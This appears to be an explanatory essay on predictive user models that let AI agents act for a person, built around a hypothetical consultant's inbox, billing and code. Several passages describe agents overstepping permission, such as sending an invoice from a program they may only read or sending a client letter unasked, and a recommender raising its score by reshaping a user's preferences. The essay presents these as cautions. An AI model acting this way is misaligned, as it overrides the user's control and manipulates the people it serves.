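# Predictive user models that let AI agents act on a person's behalf

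## What a predictive user model is and what it lets an agent do

A predictive user model is a representation of one person that a computer system uses to forecast what that person would do, choose or approve in a new case. The system builds it from records of the person's behaviour and their answers to questions. Developers now connect such models to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as editing files, sending mail and filling in forms. An accurate forecast lets an agent carry out a loosely worded request much as the person would have, but a poor one leads it to do the wrong thing in that person's name.

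Dana, a hypothetical consultant, maintains a small codebase, answers her clients' email and sends invoices once a month. One morning she tells her agent to "deal with the Miller account." Miller is a client who last emailed three days ago, complaining that a report from Dana's software had lost a column. Her project folder contains a half-finished fix, and her accounting program contains a draft invoice for the month.

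Her request mentions none of this, so the agent has to guess which files she means, because the export script has two copies, one that Miller runs and one that Dana keeps for experiments. It also has to guess the tone of a reply, since Dana writes full paragraphs to most clients but two lines without a greeting to Miller. Finally, it has to guess whether to send the invoice. Dana tends to hold an invoice back while a client has an open complaint, but she has never written that rule down and may not have noticed that she follows it.

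People often leave things out like this. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a study in which hired annotators tried to pass on complete instructions through a chat window and succeeded only 34% of the time. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks. Language models often met requirements that the prompt omitted, but inconsistently. However, putting every requirement into one prompt lowered performance, because the models of that time followed long instructions poorly.

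*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do with such gaps. It used 48 practical tasks, such as setting file permissions, each written in a complete version and in six versions with something vague or missing. Five models attempted them under four harnesses (software that supplies a model with context and runs its tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. With complete instructions, agents finished 77.0% of the tasks and almost always kept to the limits, such as which data they must not open. When the instructions omitted the goal, completion fell to 13.8%. When they omitted the limits, completion was 77.5%, but no completed run respected those limits.

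The success rate was zero partly because the evaluators scored agents against limits that nobody had told them. But Dana's unwritten rule about invoices is a limit of this kind. Under three of the four harnesses, agents asked for clarification in only about one in ten incomplete tasks. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to those requests would have raised success in the missing-limits runs from zero to 3.2%. They gave no agent a model of its user, so their result doesn't show how much a user model would help. The research agents in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which search for information and write up answers, had the same weakness. They mostly answered without recognising that a request lacked key information, and when they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on.

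### The basic terms

Kass and Finin (1989), in *The Role of User Models in Cooperative Interactive Systems*, complained that computers do what people say instead of what they mean. They blamed the lack of a user model, which they defined broadly as a store of explicit assumptions about the user that are relevant to how the system should behave. In the narrower sense that matters for agents, a user model is a stored or trained representation of one person's habits, preferences, skills and current situation.

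Kass and Finin also distinguished between looking things up in a user model and using it to simulate the user. For example, a program can look up that Dana bills Miller on the last working day of the month. It can simulate Dana to forecast that Dana will probably hold the invoice if Miller's complaint is still open on that day, even if that case has never come up before. A user model that produces such forecasts is predictive.

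A delegated action is one the agent takes for the user, with effects the user would otherwise have had to bring about. Sending Miller's invoice and installing the repaired script on his machine are delegated actions, but reminding Dana that the invoice is due is not.

An explicit instruction is one of several things that can be mistaken for a user model. An agent uses a user model to predict what a user wants when they haven't said. If Dana types "never write to clients on Sundays", the agent has a rule to follow. Even if the model predicts that she would make an exception for one client, Miller, the agent should at most ask her.

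A saved chat memory holds what Dana has told an assistant in earlier conversations. *ComBodied Agents* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of memory from the predictive model it proposes. Memory records what has happened to the person, and developers test it by checking recall. Even a flawless memory may contain no forecast about the invoice. The predictive model forecasts how things will go for this person under different choices, with a probability attached.

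Shops and streaming services keep profiles of their users too. *Learning to Personalize*, an article from around 2000, describes the two classic kinds of recommender system. One compares the contents of new items with those of items the user liked before. The other, which the music service Firefly used, finds people with similar ratings and recommends what they rated highly. Either kind of profile can rank books on bookkeeping for Dana, but neither covers how she treats a client who is annoyed with her.

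Kass and Finin call a user model generic when it treats everyone who uses a program as the same sort of person. A language model with no information about Dana does much the same, assuming that Dana means what people usually mean by such a request. That assumption is often good enough, which explains why models meet so many unstated requirements. Most consultants probably do send an invoice when it falls due, but Dana's agent goes wrong where Dana differs from them.

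### The loop

An agent with a predictive user model works in a cycle of six steps.

1. **Observe.** The system records raw behaviour, such as a sent email, a code edit or a screenshot. Each record is an observation. In Dana's case it has two years of invoices and the mail around them.
2. **Infer.** From the observations the system derives propositions, which are sentences about the user that it stores with a confidence score. One might read "Dana holds invoices while a complaint is open", with a confidence of 0.7.
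3. **Predict.** The system applies its propositions to the new case. Miller's complaint is open, so Dana would probably not bill him today.
4. **Decide.** The agent acts, asks or waits. Here the stakes come in as well as the probability, because Dana can revert a code change and cannot unsend an invoice.
5. **Act.** The agent finishes the fix, drafts a two-line reply to Miller and leaves the invoice alone.
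6. **Learn from the reaction.** Dana sends the invoice herself that afternoon, and the system lowers its confidence in the proposition.

That last step is harder than it looks, because the proposition may have been right all along. Dana may have settled the complaint with Miller in a phone call that the system never observed.

### From stereotypes to the Office Assistant

User modelling grew out of research on programs that converse in ordinary language. Kass and Finin illustrate the early problem with a traveller who asks a station attendant when the next train to the airport leaves. The attendant needs only a very crude model of people who ask questions at stations to infer that the traveller hopes to catch the train. A student who asks whether Professor Smith is teaching Expert Systems next semester is harder to help. If the answer is no, the most useful reply depends on whether the student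 wants the course, the professor or both, and working that out requires knowledge of that particular student.

Stereotypes were a popular shortcut for building user models. As Kobsa (1993) describes in *User Modeling*, a developer identified groups of users and picked a few signs of membership in each group, and the program attributed the group's traits to anyone who showed those signs. This produced first guesses quickly, but a fair number of them were wrong. Kobsa stressed that the entries in a user model are mostly assumptions. When the program drops an assumption, it must also withdraw whatever it inferred from it, unless other evidence supports the conclusion.

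In the early 1990s Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok at the MIT Media Laboratory built programs that learned from the individual instead. Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, describe one agent for electronic mail and one for scheduling meetings. Each watched its user over weeks or months and stored pairs of situations and actions. For a new email, the agent found the most similar stored situations and predicted the action that the user had taken in them. It also computed a confidence:

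confidence = (1 − (d_p / n_p) / (d_o / n_o)) × (n_t / N)

Here d_p is the distance to the nearest stored case with the predicted action, and d_o is the distance to the nearest case with a different action. n_p and n_o are the numbers of close cases of each kind, n_t is their sum, and N is the number of cases the agent consulted. Suppose the agent consults five of Dana's old emails and four are close enough to count. Of those four, she archived three, the nearest at distance 0.4, and answered one, at distance 1.0. Confidence in archiving is then (1 − 0.133) × 0.8, or about 0.69.

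The user set two thresholds for each type of action. The agent made a suggestion above the "tell-me" threshold, and above the higher "do-it" threshold it acted without asking and kept a record that the user could inspect. If Dana had set these at 0.5 and 0.9, the agent would have suggested archiving the email and waited. When a user overruled the agent, it stored the correct action in its memory as a new example. The agent already carried out all six steps of the loop on a small scale.

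In tests with simulated users, seven scheduling agents learned to make mostly correct predictions and had low confidence in almost all of the wrong ones. Maes and Kozierok expected real people to be less consistent than the simulated users. They also said the method requires work that is repetitive and that different people do differently.

Microsoft took up the idea for a mass audience. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1998) describes a prototype for Excel that estimated, from clicks, pauses and typed questions, which of about 40 problems a user was having. It used a Bayesian network, a diagram of probable causes and effects that a program updates as evidence arrives. The researchers first had human experts try the same job by watching users' screens from another room. The experts could often work out a user's goal, but they were typically uncertain.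 Their bad advice did damage because users took it seriously and started trying the features it mentioned, which the experts then read as proof that they had guessed right. Any system that learns from users' reactions can make the same mistake.

The Office Assistant that Microsoft shipped in January 1997 kept only part of the prototype. It had no lasting profile of the user, made no estimate of the user's competence, and lacked the prototype's mechanism for offering help when the user was likely enough to need it. Microsoft later dropped its paperclip character, Clippit, after what Schiaffino (2006) describes as widespread scorn from developers. The episode is weak evidence against user modelling, because the product lacked most of what it needed to model an individual user.

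### What language models changed

The older systems needed people to decide in advance what counted as evidence. Maes and Kozierok hand-coded the features of an email that their agent could compare, such as the sender and the words in the subject line. Horvitz and colleagues needed a special version of Excel that reported users' actions, and a custom language for turning streams of clicks into events like "menu surfing". A developer who moved to another application had to do much of this again.

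Language models can read mail, code and notes in their original form, and some can also read images. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) derives propositions about people from screenshots alone. Because nobody has to list in advance what the system may conclude, it can form a proposition about Dana's invoices, but it can also reach conclusions about her that nobody anticipated or checked.

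The other change is that the same kind of model can carry out the work. The agents at MIT filed messages and handled meeting invitations, and Lumière displayed advice. Meta's agent Muse can send emails, book travel, sell a car and make payments (Revell, 2026, *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent that can send emails*). *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) describes OpenClaw, Hermes and Gemini Spark as agents that read their users' mail and shop for them. *Deep Personalization* (2026) points out that in such systems, information about the user affects the whole chain of decisions and not only the wording of a response. For Dana, it affects which script the agent opens, which tool it picks and whether it stops before the invoice. A mistaken guess can now lose her money or a client, whereas in 1997 it distracted the user.

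### Accuracy, consent and control

Discussions of personal agents often conflate three questions: whether the prediction is right, whether the person agreed, and whether the person can see and stop what happens. An agent can do well on one and fail the other two.

A prediction is right if it matches what Dana does or would approve. The prediction may be that she would rather the agent did nothing. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a set of tests for personalised agents, checks both whether an agent can answer a friend's message in the user's voice and whether it stays silent when it has no good reason to write.

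Accurately predicting what a user would do does not give an agent permission to do it. Suppose the agent correctly predicts that Dana would bill Miller today, and sends the invoice from an accounting program that she had let it read but not use. The agent has overstepped, even though its prediction was right. Ding and colleagues describe a chain that runs from an observation to an event, an inferred state, a predicted course and finally an authorised intervention, and they hold that a model's statistical confidence does not establish permission for the intervention. An agent that has permission can just as easily make a mistake, as when Dana gives it full authority over billing and it charges Miller for the wrong month.

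Control is a separate matter, because Dana may have agreed to an arrangement that she can no longer follow. *Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (2026) argues for judging such agents partly by whether people can understand and contest what they do. Kobsa had asked for much the same in 1993. He wanted users to know that a program was modelling them, to be able to inspect and correct the model, and to switch it off where technically possible. He doubted that inspection would work well, since a model might hold an enormous number of trivial assumptions in a formal notation that ordinary people could not read. Propositions in plain English are readable, but Dana is still unlikely to read through several thousand of them about herself.

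She also needs to see the agent's actions early enough to correct them. Maes and Kozierok's agents reported their automated actions only after taking them. That is soon enough to fix a misfiled email, but too late to recall an invoice that Miller has already opened. Maes and Kozierok suggested that users set a higher "do-it" threshold for actions that are harder to reverse.

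## Choosing what to predict: habits, skills, stated wishes or considered judgement

Dana usually answers her client Miller late, and his complaint has been in her inbox for three days. If asked how quickly she wants to answer clients, she says the same day. If she reviewed a year of timesheets, she would find that Miller takes up a fifth of her hours and brings in a twentieth of her income, and she would decide to stop working for him.

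Each of these facts gives the agent a different target to predict. The three predictions can all be correct, but the agent can act on only one of them. A model of Dana's habits predicts that she will leave the email until tomorrow, so the agent waits. A model of her stated preference predicts that she would like a reply to go out now. A model of her considered judgement, which is what she would approve of after reflecting on the relevant facts, predicts that she would want a polite letter ending the arrangement.

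Skill, meaning what Dana knows and can do, is a fourth target. It affects how much the agent has to explain and whether Dana can check the result, but it doesn't determine what should happen to Miller.

Habits are the easiest of the four to record, but also the easiest to misread. They show revealed preferences, which are what a person's choices suggest they want. Dana's late replies could suggest that she dreads writing to Miller, has too much work, or prefers to reply after fixing the fault. Her sent mail is consistent with all three explanations, and she would need different help in each case.

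### What people say and what they choose

Asking Dana what she wants may not solve this, because people can be wrong about their own preferences. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance*, Lai, Buçinca and colleagues (2026) tested this with 50 people who regularly handle email at work. They used 16 invented emails covering every combination of four features: urgent or not, hard or easy to answer, from an important or less important sender, and routine or novel. Each participant saw 15 pairs of emails and chose the one in each pair for which they would rather have an AI draft, giving 750 choices in all.

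Effort was the only feature that reliably predicted the choices. An email that took a lot of effort to answer had almost 14 times the odds of being chosen, while urgency made no measurable difference. When participants ranked the four features afterwards, though, they put urgency first on average. They mentioned it in 20% of the reasons they gave on the spot and in 66% of their later reflections. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that a deadline sounds more professional than a wish to avoid hard work.

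They call this a complete inversion of preferences, which is too strong. Participants should have given urgency no weight, but they ranked it nearly level with effort, with mean ranks of 2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort (1 is most important).

The researchers then turned the rankings and choices into scoring rules and checked how often each rule picked the same email as the participant.

| Rule | Urgency | Effort | Sender | Type | Correct |
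|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 58.9% |
| Weights from what people said | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 57.7% |
| Weights from what people chose | 0% | 55% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 61.3% |

Always guessing the more common answer scored 55.2%, and the best machine-learning model scored 60.5%. These differences are small, and the comparison favours the last rule in the table because its weights came from the same 750 choices it then predicted. The rule based on people's statements also turned a near tie into 40% against 30%. None of the rules used any information about the individual making the choice, so a score of about 60% is weak evidence of how well a model with two years of Dana's mail could perform.

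Lai and colleagues conclude that assistants should learn from which suggestions people accept or override, and rely less on settings pages. That is reasonable advice for deciding when to offer a draft. But the study doesn't show that choices are the better target in general, because it scored people's statements by how well they matched their choices, a method that would count Dana's wish to answer clients the same day as an error.

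### From actions to motives

In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to infer why people do what they do. Their example is a student who has a chatbot do her homework. An agent that learns this habit will do her next assignment too, although she took the course to learn the subject and uses the chatbot only because she lacks the time.

In their method, a language model first turns screenshots into factual observations. A second model looks for observations from the same day that recur or conflict, and writes an "insight" about the motive behind each group. It then repeats this step on the daily insights to draw conclusions that span several days. One observation can support several insights. A user who juggles administrative tasks looks overcommitted if she is also volunteering for extra duties, or like a procrastinator if her important work is unfinished. In Dana's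 case, the system might connect her slow replies to Miller with her quick replies to everyone else and infer that she avoids him.

Nine people recorded their screens for at least four days and then gave 174 ratings, on a scale from −3 to +3, to statements about themselves. Half the statements came from the new method and half from the general user model of Shaikh and colleagues, which stays closer to observed facts. Participants rated the new method's statements as much more revealing of who they were (1.17 against −0.37) and somewhat less accurate (1.30 against 1.72). The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but with only nine participants, this is weak evidence that the new method is as accurate.

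In a second test, an agent called Dawn used the insights to propose actions for 12 other people. A comparison agent had the details of each task but not the insights. Across 140 proposals, participants rated Dawn's as better at meeting their underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84 on a seven-point scale) and both agents' as equally useful in the moment (4.87). For example, when one person was writing a project report, the comparison agent offered an outline. Dawn had inferred that she switched to social media when she felt unsure, so it offered to split the work into small steps with breaks.

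Some insights were wrong in ways that would matter to Dana. One participant was told that cooking with friends was in harmful tension with his research. He agreed that there was a tension but not that it was harmful. Another found her insights skewed because the system had watched her only during spring break. Participants judged whether the insights rang true, but a vague statement about someone's character can ring true for almost anyone. They also judged whether the proposals looked helpful. Neither test measured whether an insight predicted what the person did next.

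### What the person is able to check

An agent can use a person's motive to decide which help to offer, but the right form of that help depends on the person's skill. Zhao and colleagues point out that a software engineer hardly needs personal assistance to write a sorting function, whereas someone learning to program might. The learner may want an explanation or a hint instead of the finished function the engineer wants.

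How far an agent can rely on a person's approval also depends on that person's skill. Dana can read a change to her export script in a few minutes, run it on Miller's data and see whether the column is back. But if the agent also changes the tax line on his invoice because his company has moved abroad, and Dana doesn't know the tax rules, she can click "approve" without being able to tell whether the change is right. In that case, the agent should explain the rule or suggest that she ask her accountant. An agent that used a single overall score for Dana's competence would explain too much about the code and too little about the tax.

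A few participants in the email study raised the same issue, preferring AI drafts for emails they could easily check. Some noted that an existing template would make checking faster. But ease of checking came up in only 1.3% of participants' reasons, and neither that study nor Zhao and colleagues measured skill directly.

A person's habits can hide a lack of skill, so skill needs separate evidence. If Dana accepts 50 tax changes without editing them, her approvals don't show whether the agent was right all 50 times or she was unable to spot its mistakes.

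### The argument for emulating the user

In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern (2025) proposes an agent that takes on its user's whole outlook. He starts from the principal-agent problem, in which someone who delegates work (the principal) can't be sure that whoever does it (the agent) shares their aims. His argument has five premises.

1. **Ordinary chatbots have the wrong aims.** Their developers train one persona for everyone, towards average preferences, and earn money from advertising and subscriptions and, in time, from replacing the user.
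2. **A person is, for practical purposes, their personality, values and preferences.** Gwern excludes memories, body and brain from this definition.
3. **A language model can learn these things.** It can use the person's writing and their answers to well-chosen questions. Gwern thinks the main differences between people may take only kilobits to describe.
4. **An agent that has learned them shares the user's goals.** The user can therefore trust it as much as they trust themselves.
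5. **The agent asks when it is unsure and learns from every answer.** Mistakes and questions become rarer, and the user can concentrate on deciding what is worth doing.

Gwern says this would "weakly" solve the principal-agent problem, and he marks his confidence in the essay as "possible". The third premise is a forecast, since in the June 2026 version he was still exploring a first prototype, trained on his own writing, and complained that current chatbots imitate him badly.

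The fourth premise has a problem even if the third is true. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) observes that a robot can learn from someone's mornings that the person wants coffee, but nobody wants the robot to want coffee for itself. Likewise, Dana wants credit for her work and Friday afternoons off, and a faithful copy of her would want both for itself. Gwern clearly means the agent to amplify its user, so he would presumably add that it should want these things for Dana. But the agent wouldn't learn that aim by imitating Dana, because she wants them for herself.

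The agent must also choose which of Dana's wishes to emulate, since she wants both to please Miller and to be rid of him. Someone who bets compulsively on sport wants better odds and also wants to stop, and a person leaving a marriage may have wanted help to save it a year earlier. Gwern accepts that modelling a person's average, half-formed preferences is not enough, and he makes the user responsible for developing better ones. His method for telling good from bad when values are disputed or unstable is "you just ask your principal!" He adds that values can be allowed to drift if the drift is too slow to matter much within one lifetime.

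### What asking can and cannot settle

Gwern bases that answer on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a framework that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goals from their behaviour, on the assumption that they act efficiently to reach them. The cooperative version is a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the world, their actions and a parameter θ that describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with a range of possibilities and narrows it down by watching the human.

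Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with office supplies. θ is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward for p paperclips and q staples is:

reward = θp + (1 − θ)q

The human goes first and can make two items. The robot can then make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the robot expects the human to make two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. It sees the human make two staples, so it infers that θ is between 0 and 1/3. If every value of θ was equally likely at the start, the average is now 1/6. At that average, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes staples.

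The human can do better by teaching. Suppose θ = 0.49, so she likes staples very slightly more. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But the robot would take this as a clear preference and make 90 more staples, for a total of 46.9. If she makes one of each, the robot makes 50 of each and the total is 51, about four points higher. In a simulated navigation task with 500 different sets of goals, demonstrations chosen to teach also worked better than those chosen only to do the task well.

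Dana may therefore behave differently once she knows that the agent is learning from her. She might answer Miller within the hour to set an example for the agent, and an agent that records this as her habit will be mistaken.

In this framework, a robot gains only when the human gains, so it has a reason to ask a question whenever the answer could change what it does. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies this idea to language-model agents, with the user's intent written out in ordinary language. The agent needs an internal model of how the user would respond, so a predictive user model can help it ask questions as well as replace them. *AssistanceZero* (2025) tests the approach in the building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps build a house without knowing the plan. A widely used learning algorithm could easily build houses from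 a known plan but struggled to help when it had to work out what the person wanted.

The framework assumes that θ never changes and that the human knows it. Neither assumption holds for Dana, who hasn't yet worked out that she would drop Miller and might want to keep him after a good month. Gwern's answer to the problem of conflicting and changing desires therefore relies on a theory that doesn't address that problem.

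In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let a person's reward parameters, θ, change over time, including in response to what the AI system does. In one of their examples, Alice asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Asking Alice what she wants doesn't settle which request to follow, because she has already given two clear but conflicting answers.

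In another example, a system can raise its score by changing the user's preferences. Bob dislikes conspiracy videos, so showing him the first one lowers the system's score by 100 points. It also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which every further video adds 100. A system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, judged at each moment by his preferences at the time, will always convert him if it has more than two turns. A system that uses his initial preferences won't convert him, but if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing him the videos. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences count, such as those of the initial or the final self. All of them either rewarded unwanted influence or were so cautious that in many situations the best action was to do nothing.

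This is a serious objection to "just ask", because a person whose wishes the agent has already changed will sincerely approve of the result. The agent can also influence people in ordinary ways, such as by choosing which question to ask. "Shall I apologise to Miller?" and "Miller took a fifth of your time last year, do you want to keep him?" are both fair questions, but Dana's answers may well point in opposite directions.

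Asking can still be useful despite this objection. Carroll and colleagues note that people often help friends in acceptable ways without a theory of which self should count. An agent could do something similar by keeping Dana's answers with their dates and showing her an old answer when a new one contradicts it, though she would still have to decide between them.

### Voting for someone who hasn't made up their mind

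The political scientist Andrew Hall encountered these problems in a class of about 30 Stanford undergraduates. *Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, 2026) describes how the students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals, without knowing what the votes were for. Each student then spent a class session teaching an AI agent how they think, and the agent voted on the same ten proposals. On average, the agents' votes matched their students' votes 62% of the time.

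The instructors compare this with 50% for random votes, which is an easy baseline to beat. If most students favoured most proposals, an agent that always voted yes would also have beaten 50%. Two agents matched their students' votes on all ten proposals. One belonged to a student who had asked for questions the agent expected her to find hard, and the other to a student who had told the agent to argue with him. These methods may well be good, but the instructors picked them out after seeing the scores, and they say the test needs repeating.

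The hard part was that the students didn't know what they thought on many issues. Sometimes an agent stated a principle that its student recognised at once. One agent told its student that he really wanted transparency from companies, which he had never said but found exactly right. At other times, the instructors write, it felt more like "letting Claude do the thinking for us". An observer would find it hard to tell the two cases apart, because the student ends up agreeing with the agent in both.

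Another difficulty is that the test measured agreement with preferences the students had stated earlier, in votes cast the week before. If an hour of argument changed a student's mind, an agent that had learned the new view would lose marks, so a better grasp of the student's considered judgement could have lowered the score.

A week later the agents met in a simulated legislature, where they could buy and sell votes on three proposals with tokens. One agent sold its vote on the proposal its student cared about least and spent the tokens on the other two, which he thought was exactly what he would have wanted. Another switched sides on the proposal its student cared about most. She suspected that she had taught it what she believed but not how strongly. Dana's agent could make the same kind of mistake. If its model of her includes that she likes to keep clients happy, but not that she would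 much rather lose Miller than work for less, it could offer him a discount to calm him down.

Hall and colleagues connect this choice to Edmund Burke, who told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that a representative owes them his judgement and betrays them if he sacrifices it to their opinion. *From Delegates to Trustees* (2025) draws the same contrast between AI delegates, which mirror the preferences a person expresses, and AI trustees, which judge what would serve the person's interests. A delegate's weakness is that it flatters the person by supporting short-term wishes that do lasting harm.

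Burke's voters had chosen him to use his judgement and could remove him at the next election, whereas Dana has chosen her agent to deal with her mail. If the agent predicts that she would drop Miller on reflection, it can show her the timesheets and ask, and she may then reflect on it herself. If it sends Miller the letter instead, she never gets that chance, and nobody will find out whether the prediction was right.

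## Collecting evidence about a person with consent

Dana's agent can show her the timesheets only if she has let it read them. It could also learn about her from her old messages, code history, screen recordings, or answers to questions. These sources differ in what they reveal about her, how much of her time they take, and how many other people's information they expose.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it misses | Cost to Dana | Who else is in it |
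|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past messages | Tone, promises, how she treats each client | Phone calls, reasons she never wrote down | Almost no time | Everyone she corresponds with |
| Code history | How she names, tests and repairs things | Attempts she dropped before saving | Almost no time | Other contributors |
| Screen recordings | What she does across all her programs, and in what order | Her phone, her calls, her motives | Storage and constant exposure | Anyone who appears on screen |
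| Interview | Reasons, plans, rare cases | Habits she hasn't noticed | An hour or more of attention | People she chooses to mention |
| Chosen questions | Points on which the model is unsure | Whatever the model doesn't know to ask about | A minute or so each, but some are hard | Few people |

Old messages are easy to collect because they already exist, but an inbox gives an unbalanced picture of a person's life. Shaikh and colleagues built their general user model from the last 200 emails of each of 18 people. Some of the models put too much weight on one hobby or a recent purchase. In one case the system treated a phishing email as evidence of its recipient's interests and assigned that inference fairly high confidence. Dana's sent mail is safer evidence than her received mail because she wrote it.

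Code history records decisions. If Dana has twice removed a library that someone else added, the agent has good reason not to add it again. The history also keeps old versions of files, which may include a password she saved by mistake and then deleted.

### Why routine stops being informative

Gwern doubts that recording everything is as useful as people once thought. He argues that daily life is highly predictable and soon stops revealing anything deeper about a person, because people seldom do unusual things or examine their own preferences. Dana's 24th invoice, for example, adds little to the first 23. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used their phone almost exclusively to fill in online surveys. Another month of those recordings would probably reveal little about how this person would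 want an agent to answer a friend.

An agent can ask a person about cases that may not come up in her routine. Suppose Dana repairs small faults for free and bills for larger ones, and her limit is somewhere between 0 and 16 hours of work. The agent can ask whether she would bill for eight hours, then for four or twelve, and halve the range each time. Four answers narrow it to one hour. If the agent only watches, and repairs of random length come in, it needs to see about 30 on average to get as close. Most faults probably take her under an hour, though, so the agent might watch for years without finding the limit.

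This example assumes that Dana has a fixed limit and reports it correctly. Asking is unreliable if either assumption is false. The email study by Lai and colleagues found that people misjudge what drives their own choices.

Good questions are also hard to find. Gwern has a language model read an essay or interview, draft many questions, and write several possible answers to each before picking the most interesting question. This tends to select questions whose possible answers vary widely, because the model can't predict the reply. He finds these questions so demanding that he often needs a break after answering one. He would therefore put most of the questioning at the start and reduce it over time to a few hard questions a day.

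Passive recording still has several advantages. It takes no effort and can pick up habits that people wouldn't think to mention. In the trial of the general user model, one participant was surprised to receive a paper outline in her usual format, which she had never described to the system. Recording also catches facts that appear only once, such as a new appointment, and shows when someone's work has changed. Gwern himself accepts it as a quick way to start a model and keep it up to date. For Dana, a sensible mix would be her existing mail and code, a short interview about unusual cases, and recording only where those leave an important gap.

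### From a recording to a list of actions

A raw screen recording is bulky and hard to search. NAPsack, an open-source tool that Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues built, turns the recording into a list of actions, each with a description.

1. It takes screenshots continuously and can also log input events, meaning clicks, mouse movements, scrolling and key presses.
2. It groups neighbouring events of the same type into bursts, so two clicks in quick succession count as one.
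3. It keeps screenshots from just before and just after each burst and drops the frames in which the user did nothing.
4. It merges all events and screenshots into one sequence in order of time, since bursts of different types can overlap.
5. It cuts the sequence into chunks of 60 frames, because models tend to forget details in long inputs.
6. A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, writes a short caption for each action, such as "Clicked the 'Downloads' folder in the sidebar."

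The captions for Dana's morning might be "Opened Miller's email", "Opened the export script" and "Ran the script on Miller's file", with no record of why she did any of it.

To test the captions, one researcher recorded three ten-minute sessions at a computer, and two researchers described the actions by hand, producing 354 descriptions. A language model then scored from 0 to 1 how well the captions from each version of the pipeline matched these descriptions. Two researchers also compared the versions in pairs and picked the better match.

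| Version | Match score | Share of comparisons won | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole session at once | 0.48 | 19.2% | 295 MB |
| Split into chunks | 0.57 | 45.4% | 295 MB |
| Chunks, with frames only around interactions | 0.60 | 49.6% | 76 MB |
| The same, plus input events | 0.70 | 85.8% | 76 MB |

Dropping the idle frames cut storage by 74% with no loss of quality. The input events improved results the most because they capture quick keyboard actions, such as a single typed command, that screenshots miss. They are also the most sensitive part of the recording, since a log of Dana's key presses would include her passwords.

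The test covered only half an hour of computer use by one of the tool's own developers. The team then captioned four weeks of phone use by 20 people, about 1.9 million screenshots and 1,837 hours, which yielded some 360,000 actions. These recordings came from an older study that logged no input events, so the score of 0.70 doesn't apply to them. The team trained LongNAP, a predictive model, on the captions, so any mistakes in them carry over into the model.

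### What on-device processing protects

The phone screenshots included banking and private messages. The researchers had approval from Stanford's ethics board. They generated the captions with Google's Gemini models, through a private service that their institution had cleared for health data. They acknowledge that it would be very hard for an individual to take such precautions.

A person can instead process the recordings on their own machine. *Deep Personalization* describes Coco, a desktop assistant whose observing component can run entirely on one consumer device, such as a computer with Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card. To make this feasible, Coco skips near-identical frames and postpones most of the learning until the user is idle. The raw screen content then never leaves the machine, so no provider can leak it, sell it or hand it to a court.

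Conclusions drawn from the recording may still leave the user's device. Coco's observer passes its summary of the user to a separate agent that does the work and can also search the stored memory. If that agent runs on a company's servers, the company won't receive a screenshot of Miller's email, but it may receive the sentence "Dana avoids Miller", which Dana might well be less willing to share than the screenshot.

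Shaikh and colleagues intend general user models to run on people's own devices, but in their tests the models ran on servers that only the research team could access. Participants were therefore trusting the researchers, and one said they would never have installed the system without knowing the person behind it.

Gwern thinks local machines are the wrong choice for most people, because they don't want to maintain servers and because thieves and curious relatives can get at machines kept at home. He prefers tamper-proof cloud servers with end-to-end encryption. He rejects ordinary cloud services, partly because of the American third-party doctrine, under which people can lose constitutional protection for information they hand to a company. The Supreme Court limited the doctrine in 2018 in a case about phone location records, so Gwern overstates its effect when he says it destroys all privacy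 rights. But where Dana keeps her recordings can still affect how easily the authorities obtain them.

### What Dana needs to know before she agrees

Dana still has to consent to the recordings even if they are processed at home. Her consent is meaningful only if she knows what the system records, what it infers, who can query the result and how she can delete it.

What the system records is the easiest of these to explain, as long as the explanation is exact. Asking to take screenshots is very different from asking to take screenshots and record every key the person presses.

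Inferences are harder to explain because they are open-ended. In a five-day trial of the general user model with five people, the system inferred that one participant was unhappy with their job and another was struggling to fix bugs, and both marked the statements as correct. Some participants found such statements funny, and one found them judgmental. Dana can't approve each inference beforehand, but a system could record her for a day, show her what it inferred, and then ask whether to continue.

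Queries matter because the general user model is designed to serve other programs. A mail program might query it to decide which notifications can wait. If the same program can search everything in the model, its searches can also reveal that Dana is short of money. She needs to know which programs have access to which subjects.

Deletion may not remove everything a system has learned about a person. Users of the general user model can edit or delete its propositions, but when the system lowers a proposition's confidence to zero, it only hides the proposition from ordinary queries and keeps it for transparency. Deletion is harder once a developer has trained a model on the evidence. A version of LongNAP called powerNAP learns continuously and discards each recording after use, but whatever it learned from the recording stays in the model. Gwern proposes keeping everything in a log that the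 system only adds to, from which developers can retrain the model at any time. Retraining without certain entries would remove their influence, but only if Dana is allowed to delete entries from the log.

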